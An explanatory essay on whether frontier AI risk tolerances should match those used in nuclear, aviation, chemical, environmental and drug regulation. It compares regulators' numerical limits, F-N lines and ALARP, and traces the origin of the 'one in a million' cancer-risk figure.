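# Consistency with other safety regulation as an argument about AI risk tolerance

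## How regulators say how much risk is tolerable

A risk tolerance, or risk threshold, is the highest probability of a stated harm that a regulator permits over a stated period or unit of activity. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation, shipping and chemical plants write such limits down, usually as numbers. Nobody has settled on a corresponding number for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level available. Some writers argue that AI developers should face the tolerance, or the value of life, that regulators already apply to other hazards. This is the consistency argument, and a limit cited in it as a guide for AI is a precedent. Whether the argument works depends partly on what the borrowed numbers measure.

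### What a tolerance contains

A limit such as "one in a million" has to specify a harm, the people who may suffer it and a span of time, and the number changes when any of these does. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of releasing toxic gas. A release would make all 500 people living nearby ill, and each would have a 10% chance of dying. Multiplying the two probabilities gives each resident a 1-in-100,000 chance of death per year. The yearly chance of illness is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of death over forty years is about 1 in 2,500. If the expected deaths are averaged over a country of 50 million, the yearly risk of death per person is 1 in 10 billion. Switching between these figures doesn't make anyone safer, but halving the probability of a release would, and it would halve all of them.

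Averages have misled people about real hazards too. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 account of how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes its decisions, put the yearly risk of death from the use of gas at 1 in 1,510,000 across the whole population. That is trivial by most standards, but HSE stepped up enforcement because the risk fell more heavily on tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks.

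Differences in units and scope also make limits hard to compare. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, so comparing them requires a conversion. The paper also describes how American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast. The Federal Aviation Administration later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a writer who had quoted the old figure as the tolerance for a whole launch would have understated it by a factor of three.

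### One victim or many

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a hazard kills a particular exposed person. Regulators limit it so that nobody bears a disproportionate share of the danger. A low individual risk can still add up to many deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of a fatal technical failure. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, one person dies every hundred years on average, but if it sells 10 million, a hundred people die every year, though each owner's risk is the same.

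A hundred deaths in separate crashes also differ from a hundred deaths in one explosion. Societal risk, in the sense that most regulators use, is the yearly probability of a single event that kills at least a given number of people. Engineers display it on a chart with the number of deaths N along the bottom and, up the side, the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more, both on logarithmic scales. The regulator then draws a limit on the same chart, called an F-N line:

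F(N) ≤ C / N^α

Here C is the frequency permitted for events that kill one person or more, and α fixes how steeply the line falls.

With α = 1, the line has a slope of −1 on the logarithmic chart, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, describe two systems that just meet such a line with C = 1. One kills ten people once every ten years on average, and the other kills a hundred people once a century. Both cause one expected death a year, so the limit is neutral between many small accidents and a few large ones.

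With α = 2 the slope is −2, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. The Dutch line for hazardous installations has this slope. It permits fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones, which its defenders justify by the public's particular aversion to disasters. If a line with slope −1 and a line with slope −2 agree at ten deaths, they differ by a factor of 10 at a hundred deaths and by a factor of 100,000 at a million. When someone extends a line drawn for chemical plants to the scale of an AI catastrophe, the slope therefore soon matters more than the starting point.

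Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that F-N lines yield inconsistent verdicts, as the two systems above show. If the limit for each system alone is 1/N and the limit for the pair is 2/N, the pair may cause accidents with ten or more deaths at a rate of 0.2 a year. It causes them at a rate of 0.11. Each system is exactly at its own limit, but the pair is at little more than half its limit, only because the two were assessed together. The test depends only on the point where a system's curve comes closest to the line. Evans and Verlander would rather minimise expected harm directly. The flaw matters for AI because a regulator could apply the test to one model, one developer or the whole industry. HSE admitted that the technique had drawbacks but kept it "in the absence of much else".

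### Three zones instead of one limit

Many regulators draw more than one boundary between permitted and forbidden risks. The scheme that HSE made standard in Britain has two, which create three zones. Above the upper boundary, a risk is unacceptable, and HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Below the lower boundary, the risk is broadly acceptable, and regulators usually ask for little more. Between the two, the risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further reductions would grossly outweigh the benefit.

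The word "grossly" tilts the balance towards safety. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. A valve expected to prevent 0.01 deaths over its lifetime would then be worth £10,000, but an operator could not refuse to install it just because it cost £12,000. The operator presumably could refuse if the valve cost £1 million. Critics have called the principle vague and blamed it for stifling innovation, but it has spread from British law to American nuclear and aerospace practice and to international shipping.

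The zones combine three tests of acceptable risk, each of which HSE thought inadequate alone. A fixed cap on individual risk protects everyone equally, but it tends to make regulators plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that problem but sets no upper limit on risk. Demanding the best available technology ignores cost, and would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicines factories. HSE's scheme caps individual risk, weighs costs against benefits below the cap, and expects good technical practice throughout. In June 2025 HSE was moving the scheme to new web pages. It did not intend to change the scheme's principles, but it was reviewing the ALARP guidelines that its inspectors use.

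Anyone who uses these boundaries as a precedent for AI therefore has to say which one they mean. For members of the British public, the two differ by a factor of 100. Neither boundary describes the risk levels that industry achieves. HSE remarked that its upper limits "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better.

### Where the levels come from

Koessler and colleagues reviewed risk thresholds in several industries and found three main ways of choosing them. Some regulators look at revealed preferences, the risks that people already accept when they drive or that society accepts from a competing industry. American nuclear regulators, for instance, compared nuclear power with coal. According to TU Delft, a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences started with a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, typical of young men in traffic, and multiplied it by a factor that depends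 on how voluntary and how beneficial the activity is. The factor is 100 for mountain climbing and 0.01 for living next to a factory. This approach assumes that accident statistics reflect the risks society has found acceptable, but they may reflect only the risks it has failed to prevent.

Most regulators, however, appear to have reviewed the limits in other industries or countries and adopted something similar, which may be why so many of them use the same figure for individual risk. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because they didn't reach it independently. They don't agree on limits for societal risk. *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials*, by Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues, surveys these limits. On Koessler and colleagues' reading of the survey, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from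 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion per year.

HSE recommended comparing a novel hazard with similar existing ones, but it was cautious about applying the same limit to different hazards. It based its limit for multiple deaths on a single case, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. It warned that this limit might not suit hazards as different as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Writing about nuclear power, HSE also denied that precisely the same limits should govern every industry, because some risks are arguably easier to accept than others.

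The remaining method is cost-benefit analysis, which few regulators have carried out systematically. Shipping is the main exception. According to *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), a submission by IACS, an association of ship classification societies, Britain proposed a formal method of safety assessment to the International Maritime Organization in 1993, and the organisation has revised its guidelines several times since adopting them in 2002. Maritime regulators also borrowed part of the method from aviation. They calculated aviation's economic benefit per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would be a suitable measure for AI, because it misses benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. They also suggest that AI's benefits may be unlike any other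 industry's, in which case regulators may have to do the cost-benefit analysis from scratch, with little help from the precedents.

### How frontier AI differs

AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead of estimated probabilities of harm. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards. For example, a company might test whether a model can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, and add protections if it can. In June 2024, when Koessler and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind, but no company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Regulators had only begun to discuss such limits, and Koessler and colleagues name no regulator that had put a number on the tolerable probability of an AI catastrophe. The question was still unsettled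 in April 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists both setting risk criteria and deciding to accept a risk among unresolved problems, and describes emerging safety practices for frontier AI as "often misaligned with" established risk management.

The preference for capability thresholds is practical, because there are few past incidents from which to estimate risk. The relevant information is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that had to meet a numerical risk limit would also have a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Capability tests give firmer results but measure something less important, since harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society is prepared. Koessler and colleagues recommend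 using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. The company or regulator first states a tolerable risk, then models how a capability could lead to deaths or damage, and uses the model to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the tolerable level without safeguards. Developers who skip these steps may unknowingly permit far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, or the reverse. AI safety policy can therefore be inconsistent within itself, whether or not it is consistent with the regulation of nuclear reactors.

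AI also makes it harder to decide which risk to count. Cyberattacks happened before language models existed, so a tolerance for them would normally apply to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. The added risk has to be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline is open to dispute, since it could be a world without AI or one that already contains rival models. If every developer includes its rivals' recklessness in the baseline, each can call its own contribution small.

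### Three conclusions from the same precedents

The strict version of the consistency argument starts from the very low accident probabilities that regulators permit in nuclear power and aviation. An AI catastrophe could kill far more people than any such accident, so AI developers should have to show that its probability is at least as low. Asking less of them would mean valuing the same lives less because the danger comes from software.

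The lenient version of the consistency argument starts from hazards that society tolerates, such as cars and older industrial plants. On this view, regulators already treat new hazards more harshly than old ones that are at least as dangerous, and a very strict limit on AI would repeat that bias. Consistency would then require a looser limit.

Other writers conclude that the precedents are too inconsistent to guide regulators, and that a limit for AI would need some other justification. The tolerances differ by many orders of magnitude, so anyone can find a precedent for either a strict limit or a loose one.

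## What nuclear, aviation, environmental and health regulators tolerate

Most of the figures that writers on AI borrow come from policy statements and guidance, and few are legally binding. Regulators based some on accident records and others on the risks of a rival industry. The most famous, aviation's one-in-a-billion figure, depends on a guess acknowledged as arbitrary in the official guidance.

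### Nuclear power in the United States

American law requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection", which Congress left regulators to define. For decades they used no numerical standard, partly because nobody had a method for calculating the risk from an ordinary reactor until 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began serious work on numerical goals only after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, traces the figures through several drafts.

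In 1980 the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety proposed the first detailed set of limits, based on a comparison with coal. It started from an estimate that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large plant generates in a year. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and should aim for fewer than two. The upper limit therefore equalled the lowest estimate for coal. The committee proposed limits five times stricter for early deaths.

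When the NRC adopted its final policy in 1986, coal survived only in words. The risk to society from nuclear power should be "comparable to or less than" the risk of generating electricity by "viable competing technologies". The numbers came from a comparison with risks that people already run:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
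- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Roughly 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year at that time, and about 1 in 500 died of cancer. The yearly limits follow:

5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ for prompt death, or 1 in 2 million

2 × 10⁻³ × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ for fatal cancer, or 1 in 500,000

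The NRC chose 0.1% by judgement. It thought the figure low enough that people near a plant would have "no special concern", and added that a plant above it would not necessarily pose a significant extra risk. The limits are fractions of other risks, so they would loosen if more Americans died in car crashes.

Both goals limit individual risk. The advisory committee pointed out that even the cancer goal, which the NRC had framed as protecting a population, does not depend on how many people are exposed. A reactor beside a city and a reactor in a desert could both meet it, and the NRC addresses that difference in its siting rules. The trial version of the policy, issued in 1983, also excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the NRC saw no basis for measuring those risks. Deliberate misuse is a large part of what people fear from AI, and the goals include no figure for it.

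AI writers most readily quote a different NRC figure, a 1-in-10,000 chance of severe core damage per reactor-year. Core damage need not kill anyone, since the containment building may hold the radioactive material, as it largely did at Three Mile Island. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, defended the same figure in 1981 on the grounds that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island should happen no more than once in several decades across the whole fleet. A fleet of 250 reactors at the limit would average one every forty years.

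The NRC included the core-damage figure in its trial policy but left it out of the final one. In 1990 it restored the figure as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark", but told its staff not to impose it as a requirement, because risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. In a later paper, NRC staff wrote that the safety goal policy "was not a regulation" but influenced regulatory actions. For example, staff use it when deciding whether to order improvements at existing plants. They treat a change as a clearly substantial gain if it cuts the yearly probability of core damage by 1 in 10,000 or more, and then ask whether the gain justifies the cost. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of AI with four other industries, wrongly say that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate a risk below 1 in 10,000.

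The 1986 policy also proposed a second subsidiary figure: a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. It did not define a large release. Staff spent years on a definition and found that any plausible one would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. In 1993 the NRC let them stop, and they relied instead on the core-damage figure and a 1-in-10 limit on the chance that containment fails once the core is damaged. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, ten times looser than the large-release guideline. The NRC alone has therefore produced at least five numbers that could be cited as the American nuclear risk tolerance.

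### Nuclear and industrial risk in Britain

The British figures also originated in nuclear regulation. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so two years later and then extended the scheme to other industries. The boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". Below 1 in a million per year, the risk to either group is broadly acceptable.

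HSE best explains its lowest figure, an additional risk of death of 1 in a million per year. A typical person's yearly risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100, so the addition is tiny. It is also close to the risk that most people accept without much thought from mains electricity, which saves many more lives than it takes. The limit for workers has a weaker basis. HSE derived it from the activities that are hardest to control and from international agreements. It then set the limit for the public at a tenth of that, as a matter of judgement.

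These upper limits are loose. Someone exposed to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death every year for eighty years has a nearly 1% chance of dying from it. In 1999/2000 the actual yearly risk of death for workers was only 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. HSE is also stricter where limiting risk costs less. It generally advises against permission for new houses near an existing chemical plant if residents would face a risk above 10 in a million a year, because refusing permission costs much less than altering a plant that already has houses nearby.

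HSE treats the risk from a site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year, a criterion it took from Canvey Island. The limit applies to everything one company operates at one location, or to a whole pipeline. HSE calls all its criteria "merely guidelines", and an employer who meets them must still by law keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

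The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, uses the same boundaries for individuals. The consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets the upper level for anyone's risk of death from radiation accidents at 1 in 10,000 a year and the lower level at 1 in a million. It also sets two levels for societal risk. The yearly chance that accidents at a site cause 100 or more deaths should be below 1 in 100,000, and inspectors should not press for improvements once it falls below 1 in 10 million. The count includes deaths from cancer, which may occur decades later and far from the site.

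ONR says the framework "has no legal status". An old plant that exceeds an upper level may keep running if the operator can show that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, ONR would consider closing it. The draft calls the levels "risk indicators"; earlier editions called them "numerical targets". ONR expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the UK Government promises an expert panel on how to interpret the whole framework.

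### The Dutch limits

The Netherlands has gone further than Britain in turning such numbers into law. *Premises for Risk Management*, a government policy paper of the late 1980s, started from the age group with the lowest death rate, children between ten and fourteen, whose yearly risk of death was about 1 in 10,000. It held that a hazardous installation should add no more than 1% to that risk. Dutch law therefore limits the individual risk of death at homes near chemical plants to 1 in a million a year, the level below which British regulators generally don't seek further reductions.

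The Dutch limit on societal risk begins at 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill ten people or more, and falls with the square of the number of deaths:

F(N) ≤ 10⁻³ / N², for N ≥ 10

Dutch nuclear regulations limit accidents causing 100 prompt deaths to a frequency of 1 in 10 million a year, and those causing 1,000 to 1 in a billion a year. For chemical plants, the authorities long treated the same figures as guide values that they could exceed if they gave reasons.

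At 50 deaths, the Dutch line permits a frequency of 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's criterion. Some of the gap arises because HSE's criterion marks the worst risk that ministers would tolerate from a large existing complex, whereas the Dutch line began as a planning standard. If HSE's criterion is extended with a slope of −1, the gap grows to a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths because the Dutch line is steeper.

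### Aviation

US rules for airliners require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all flight controls, and a catastrophic one would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of those on board. The rule gives no number, but in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets "extremely improbable" as a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight-hour, averaged over a typical flight. Manufacturers may propose another way of complying, but in practice they design to this number. The limits are looser for less serious conditions, at about 10⁻⁷ per hour for a "hazardous" one, which might kill a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for a "major" one.

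The European guidance on the equivalent rule, AMC 25.1309, explains where the one in a billion came from:

1. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe causes, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
2. About 10% of those accidents resulted from failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷.
3. Regulators decided that a new design should do no worse than this.
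4. Nobody can check a total for the whole aircraft until engineers have analysed every system. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the total equally among them: 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The guidance says that regulators "arbitrarily" assumed an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions. Had they assumed 1,000, the limit for each would be one in ten billion per flight hour instead of one in a billion, but the total permitted risk would be the same.

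Quoting 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the tolerable chance of a crash therefore understates the tolerated risk by a factor of 100 for system failures alone, and by more once pilot error, weather and maintenance are included. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, flies 75 million hours in total. Any single catastrophic condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.075 times over the life of the fleet, so it will probably never happen. All hundred conditions together would be expected to cause about 7.5 accidents.

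Besides the 10⁻⁹ limit, the FAA rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. Engineers have to show this by examining the design, and the requirement guards against errors in the calculation. A writer who applies only the 10⁻⁹ limit to AI omits this safeguard and keeps the part of aviation's standard that depends most on good data.

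### Cancer from pollution and at work

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expresses the risk it tolerates as the additional chance of developing cancer over a lifetime of exposure, usually taken as 70 years. Federal regulations on cleaning up contaminated land treat a lifetime risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as generally acceptable. The EPA starts from 1 in a million where no other standard determines the limit, and may move towards 1 in 10,000 for reasons such as cost or technical difficulty.

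In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about vinyl chloride, that the EPA had to decide what level of toxic air emissions was safe without considering cost, and only then weigh cost in choosing a further margin of safety. In response, the EPA's 1989 rule on benzene emissions presumed that a lifetime risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person was acceptable, and aimed to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. The EPA chose the 1 in 10,000 figure after reviewing other everyday risks and its own past decisions. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to consider further rules if an industry's emissions leave the most exposed person with a risk above 1 in a million. A court confirmed in 2008 that those rules need not bring the risk down to that level.

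The 1 in a million figure has an older source in food regulation. In 1973 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 million as the standard for traces of cancer-causing animal drugs in meat. It followed a figure that the statisticians Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan had offered in 1961 as an example of "virtual safety". The FDA's final rule, issued in 1977, relaxed the standard to 1 in a million.

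In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, without estimating how many deaths this would prevent. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980. Four of the nine justices, in an opinion by John Paul Stevens, held that OSHA must first find that a risk is significant. Stevens wrote that a 1-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. He added that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket", but OSHA has used 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as its benchmark ever since.

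That benchmark, which began as an illustration in a judicial opinion, determines when OSHA may regulate. It doesn't cap the risk that remains afterwards, because the law requires OSHA to protect workers only as far as is feasible. In 2006, OSHA limited exposure to hexavalent chromium, a metal compound used in plating and welding. It estimated that the new limit would still leave 10 to 45 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers exposed for a working lifetime. The top of that range is 45 times the benchmark. Spread over 45 years, it is 1 in 1,000 per year, the same as HSE's upper limit for workers.

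### Medicines

The FDA sets no general ceiling on the risk from a new drug. The law requires it to refuse a drug that hasn't been shown to be safe, but the agency treats a drug as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it. Since 2012 Congress has required the agency to set out that judgement in a structured form, which has no numerical thresholds and covers the seriousness of the disease, the other treatments available, the benefits, the risks and ways to manage those risks.

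Two decisions show how much the tolerated risk can vary. The maker of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, withdrew it in 2005 after patients developed a brain infection that is often fatal. The risk in the trials was about 1 in 1,000. The FDA allowed the drug back in 2006 under a restricted programme, because it helped patients who had few good alternatives. RotaShield, a vaccine against a common stomach virus, caused a bowel obstruction, usually a treatable one, in roughly 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants. In 1999 American health authorities stopped recommending it and the manufacturer withdrew it. The recipients were healthy, and few American children died of the virus.

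Drug approval is thus a precedent for a procedure that, applied to AI, would require developers to show that benefits exceed risks. A large enough benefit could then justify a risk that any of the nuclear limits would exclude. However, patients benefit from the drugs that endanger them and can refuse to take them, while people living near a reactor mostly can't refuse the risk. The NRC's goals for protecting those people don't depend on the value of the electricity.

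### The figures on a yearly scale

Comparing these tolerances requires assumptions. Dividing a lifetime risk by the years of exposure treats the risk as constant, though most cancers appear late in life. The EPA also counts cancer cases, including those that patients survive. It uses deliberately pessimistic estimates of how potent a chemical is, whereas the NRC uses mean estimates and ONR asks for best estimates. The real risk permitted by an EPA limit of 1 in 10,000 is therefore lower than 1 in 10,000.

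The annual risk implied by an hourly limit depends on hours of use, and the table assumes 3,000 flight-hours per aircraft per year. A frontier model has no obvious equivalent. If it were treated as one aircraft flying continuously, its yearly limit would be about 1 in 114,000 for each failure condition. If each of a million simultaneous copies counted as an aircraft, the same hourly limit would permit almost nine catastrophes a year.

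In the last column, "legal limit" means a figure in a binding rule, "design target" means a figure engineers use to show compliance with a rule, and "policy goal" means a figure that guides a regulator's own decisions.

| Precedent | Figure as stated | Yearly equivalent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, prompt death within a mile | 0.1% of other accident risk | 1 in 2 million per person | Policy goal |
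| NRC, fatal cancer within ten miles | 0.1% of other cancer risk | 1 in 500,000 per person | Policy goal |
| NRC, core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 per reactor | Policy goal |
| HSE, upper limits on individual risk | 1 in 1,000 (workers), 1 in 10,000 (public) per year | Same | Policy goal |
| HSE, broadly acceptable risk | 1 in a million per year | Same | Policy goal |
| HSE, 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 per year | 1 in 5,000 per site | Policy goal |
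| ONR, 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 (upper), 1 in 10 million (lower) per year | Same, per site | Policy goal |
| Netherlands, individual risk | 1 in a million per year | Same | Legal limit |
| Netherlands, N or more deaths | 10⁻³ / N² per year | 1 in 10 million per site at N = 100 | Legal limit for reactors; policy goal for chemical plants |
| FAA, one catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour | 1 in 330,000 per aircraft | Design target |
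| FAA, all such conditions together | 10⁻⁷ per flight-hour (implied) | 1 in 3,300 per aircraft | Basis of the design target |
| EPA, contaminated land | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million per lifetime | 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 70 million per person | Legal limit, with discretion within the range |
| OSHA, significant risk at work | 1 in 1,000 per 45-year working life | 1 in 45,000 per worker | Policy goal; permits regulation but does not cap risk |
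| FDA, new drugs | None | None | Case-by-case weighing of benefit and risk |

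## Do these regulators agree on one level of individual risk?

If regulators of unrelated hazards all tolerated about the same yearly risk of death for one person, a writer on AI could cite that level without having to argue over which industry to copy. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators use 1 in a million a year. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former ExxonMobil engineer puts the largest yearly risk that industry routinely accepts from a single source higher, at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. That is about an average American's risk of dying in a car crash. Mature safety regimes supposedly converge on the range between these two figures, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ a year.

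### How far the limits cluster

Ehrhart and colleagues' survey for the American railway regulator gives this claim some support. Most of the limits they list for deaths among the public from plants, pipelines, ships and railways fall inside the band. Nine entries are exactly 1 in a million a year, including those for the Netherlands, Malaysia, Western Australia and a county in California. Hong Kong permits 1 in 100,000 and Queensland 1 in 20,000. No limit for the public is above 1 in 10,000. Only a few accident limits fall below the band, such as 1 in 2 million for hospitals and schools in New South Wales and 1 in 10 million for vulnerable sites in Belgium. A spread of three orders of magnitude is modest for so many countries and hazards.

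However, regulators that use the figure of one in a million per year do not always use it as the same boundary. In the Netherlands it is the maximum permitted risk. For the International Maritime Organization and the London Underground it is the level below which no further improvements need to be considered, and both tolerate a risk to passengers of up to 1 in 10,000 if it is as low as reasonably practicable. A ship that exposed its passengers to a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 could therefore be acceptable, while a Dutch chemical plant that exposed nearby residents to the same risk would be at 50 times its limit.

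Limits for workers are looser still. Ship crews and Underground staff are allowed a risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the top of the band, and NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. A defender of the convergence claim can fairly answer that these people chose their jobs. Ehrhart and colleagues cite a 1969 estimate by Chauncey Starr, an early analyst of technological risk, that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones. The claim is more plausible if it covers only involuntary risks, the kind that most victims of an AI catastrophe would have faced.

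Cancer limits are a harder problem, because people do not choose to breathe polluted air. The American "one in a million" for cancer is a lifetime risk, unlike the British "one in a million", which is annual. The American figure is equivalent to 1 in 70 million a year, one-seventieth of the bottom of the band. Health Canada's figure of 1 in 100,000 per lifetime, cited in *Occurrence of Phthalate Esters in Coffee and Risk Assessment*, comes to 1 in 7 million a year.

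The risks that agencies accept in practice may also differ from the limits they announce. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) reviewed 132 decisions by American federal agencies to find what level of cancer risk triggers regulation and whether the agencies were consistent. According to *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991), the review concluded that the level accepted in practice was about 1 in 10,000 per lifetime, a hundred times higher than the well-known figure of 1 in a million. This is about 1 in 700,000 per year, just inside the band, so the overall result favours convergence.

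The regulators' separate decisions do not agree on one level of individual risk. Kelly, citing the same review, reports that the EPA's target risk for arsenic alone varied a millionfold between rules. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) note that the size of the exposed population and the cost of control also influenced whether agencies regulated the smaller risks. If tolerance varies with cost, the average over the 132 decisions summarises a series of trade-offs rather than a level that anybody chose, and there is no reason to expect the same trade-offs for AI.

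### Where "one in a million" came from

Even perfect agreement would prove little if the regulators had copied one another. Kelly, a toxicology consultant who thought American clean-up standards were far too expensive, tried to find out who first chose one in a million as the acceptable risk of cancer. She asked the White House, the EPA, the FDA, Greenpeace, two former heads of the EPA and many others. None of them could document where the number came from. One person guessed that it came from the chance of being struck by lightning, and someone at a federal agency told her she shouldn't be asking.

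Kelly traced it to a 1959 scare over traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller found in cranberries just before Thanksgiving. The government asked the National Cancer Institute how to tell which exposures to such substances were safe, and the statistician Nathan Mantel had to work out how many laboratory animals a safety test needed. He and W. Ray Bryan could not answer without first defining "safe", so they offered their figure of 1 in 100 million. Mantel and Bryan (1961) does not derive the figure. Kelly reports that when Mantel was asked how he had chosen it, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

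The FDA needed such a number because of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a hormone that farmers used to fatten cattle. The law permitted cancer-causing animal drugs only if no residue remained in the meat, so the agency had to decide how small a trace a test should be able to detect. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of notes on the agency's published notices, quotes its reasons for loosening Mantel and Bryan's figure to 1 in a million. The FDA thought the original figure "unduly limiting" and wanted the highest figure that would not significantly increase the risk of cancer, so that farmers could go on using the drugs. It admitted that it was "difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000", and took the more cautious number.

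The FDA meant this as a level of risk so close to zero that regulators could ignore it, and said explicitly that it was not defining an acceptable level of residues in meat. As other agencies adopted the number for pesticides and waste sites, many came to treat it as the most risk anyone should tolerate. Kelly compares this to deciding that a car moving at less than one mile per hour is practically stationary, then making one mile per hour the motorway speed limit.

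Her account is somewhat oversimplified. She writes that the FDA received only two comments on its proposal, but in its 1979 notice the agency described many complaints that 1 in 100 million was unnecessarily strict. The choice was a compromise, and the agency defended it in public. Some later uses of the one-in-a-million figure also had a firmer legal basis than the word "myth" suggests. Turner (2011) describes the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 as allowing no more than a one-in-a-million risk of cancer from pesticide residues in food.

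A rough calculation shows how little evidence a copied figure adds. Suppose a regulator who studies the question carefully is twice as likely to choose a given tolerance if it is right as if it is wrong. If ten regulators reach the same figure independently, the odds in its favour are multiplied by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If one studies the question and nine copy the answer, the odds only double. Copying can still add a little evidence, since a regulator can examine a borrowed number and reject it, but few of the officials Kelly contacted could have examined the reasons for a figure whose source they didn't know.

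The FDA's choice explains the American cancer rules much better than the yearly limits on accidents. The British and Dutch governments argued for 1 in a million a year from other data, mainly ordinary death rates, so their agreement is less suspect. Both arguments still depend on a judgement about how large an addition to ordinary risk is acceptable. Regulators also tend to choose powers of ten, and there are only four from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, so a fair number of regulators would agree by chance.

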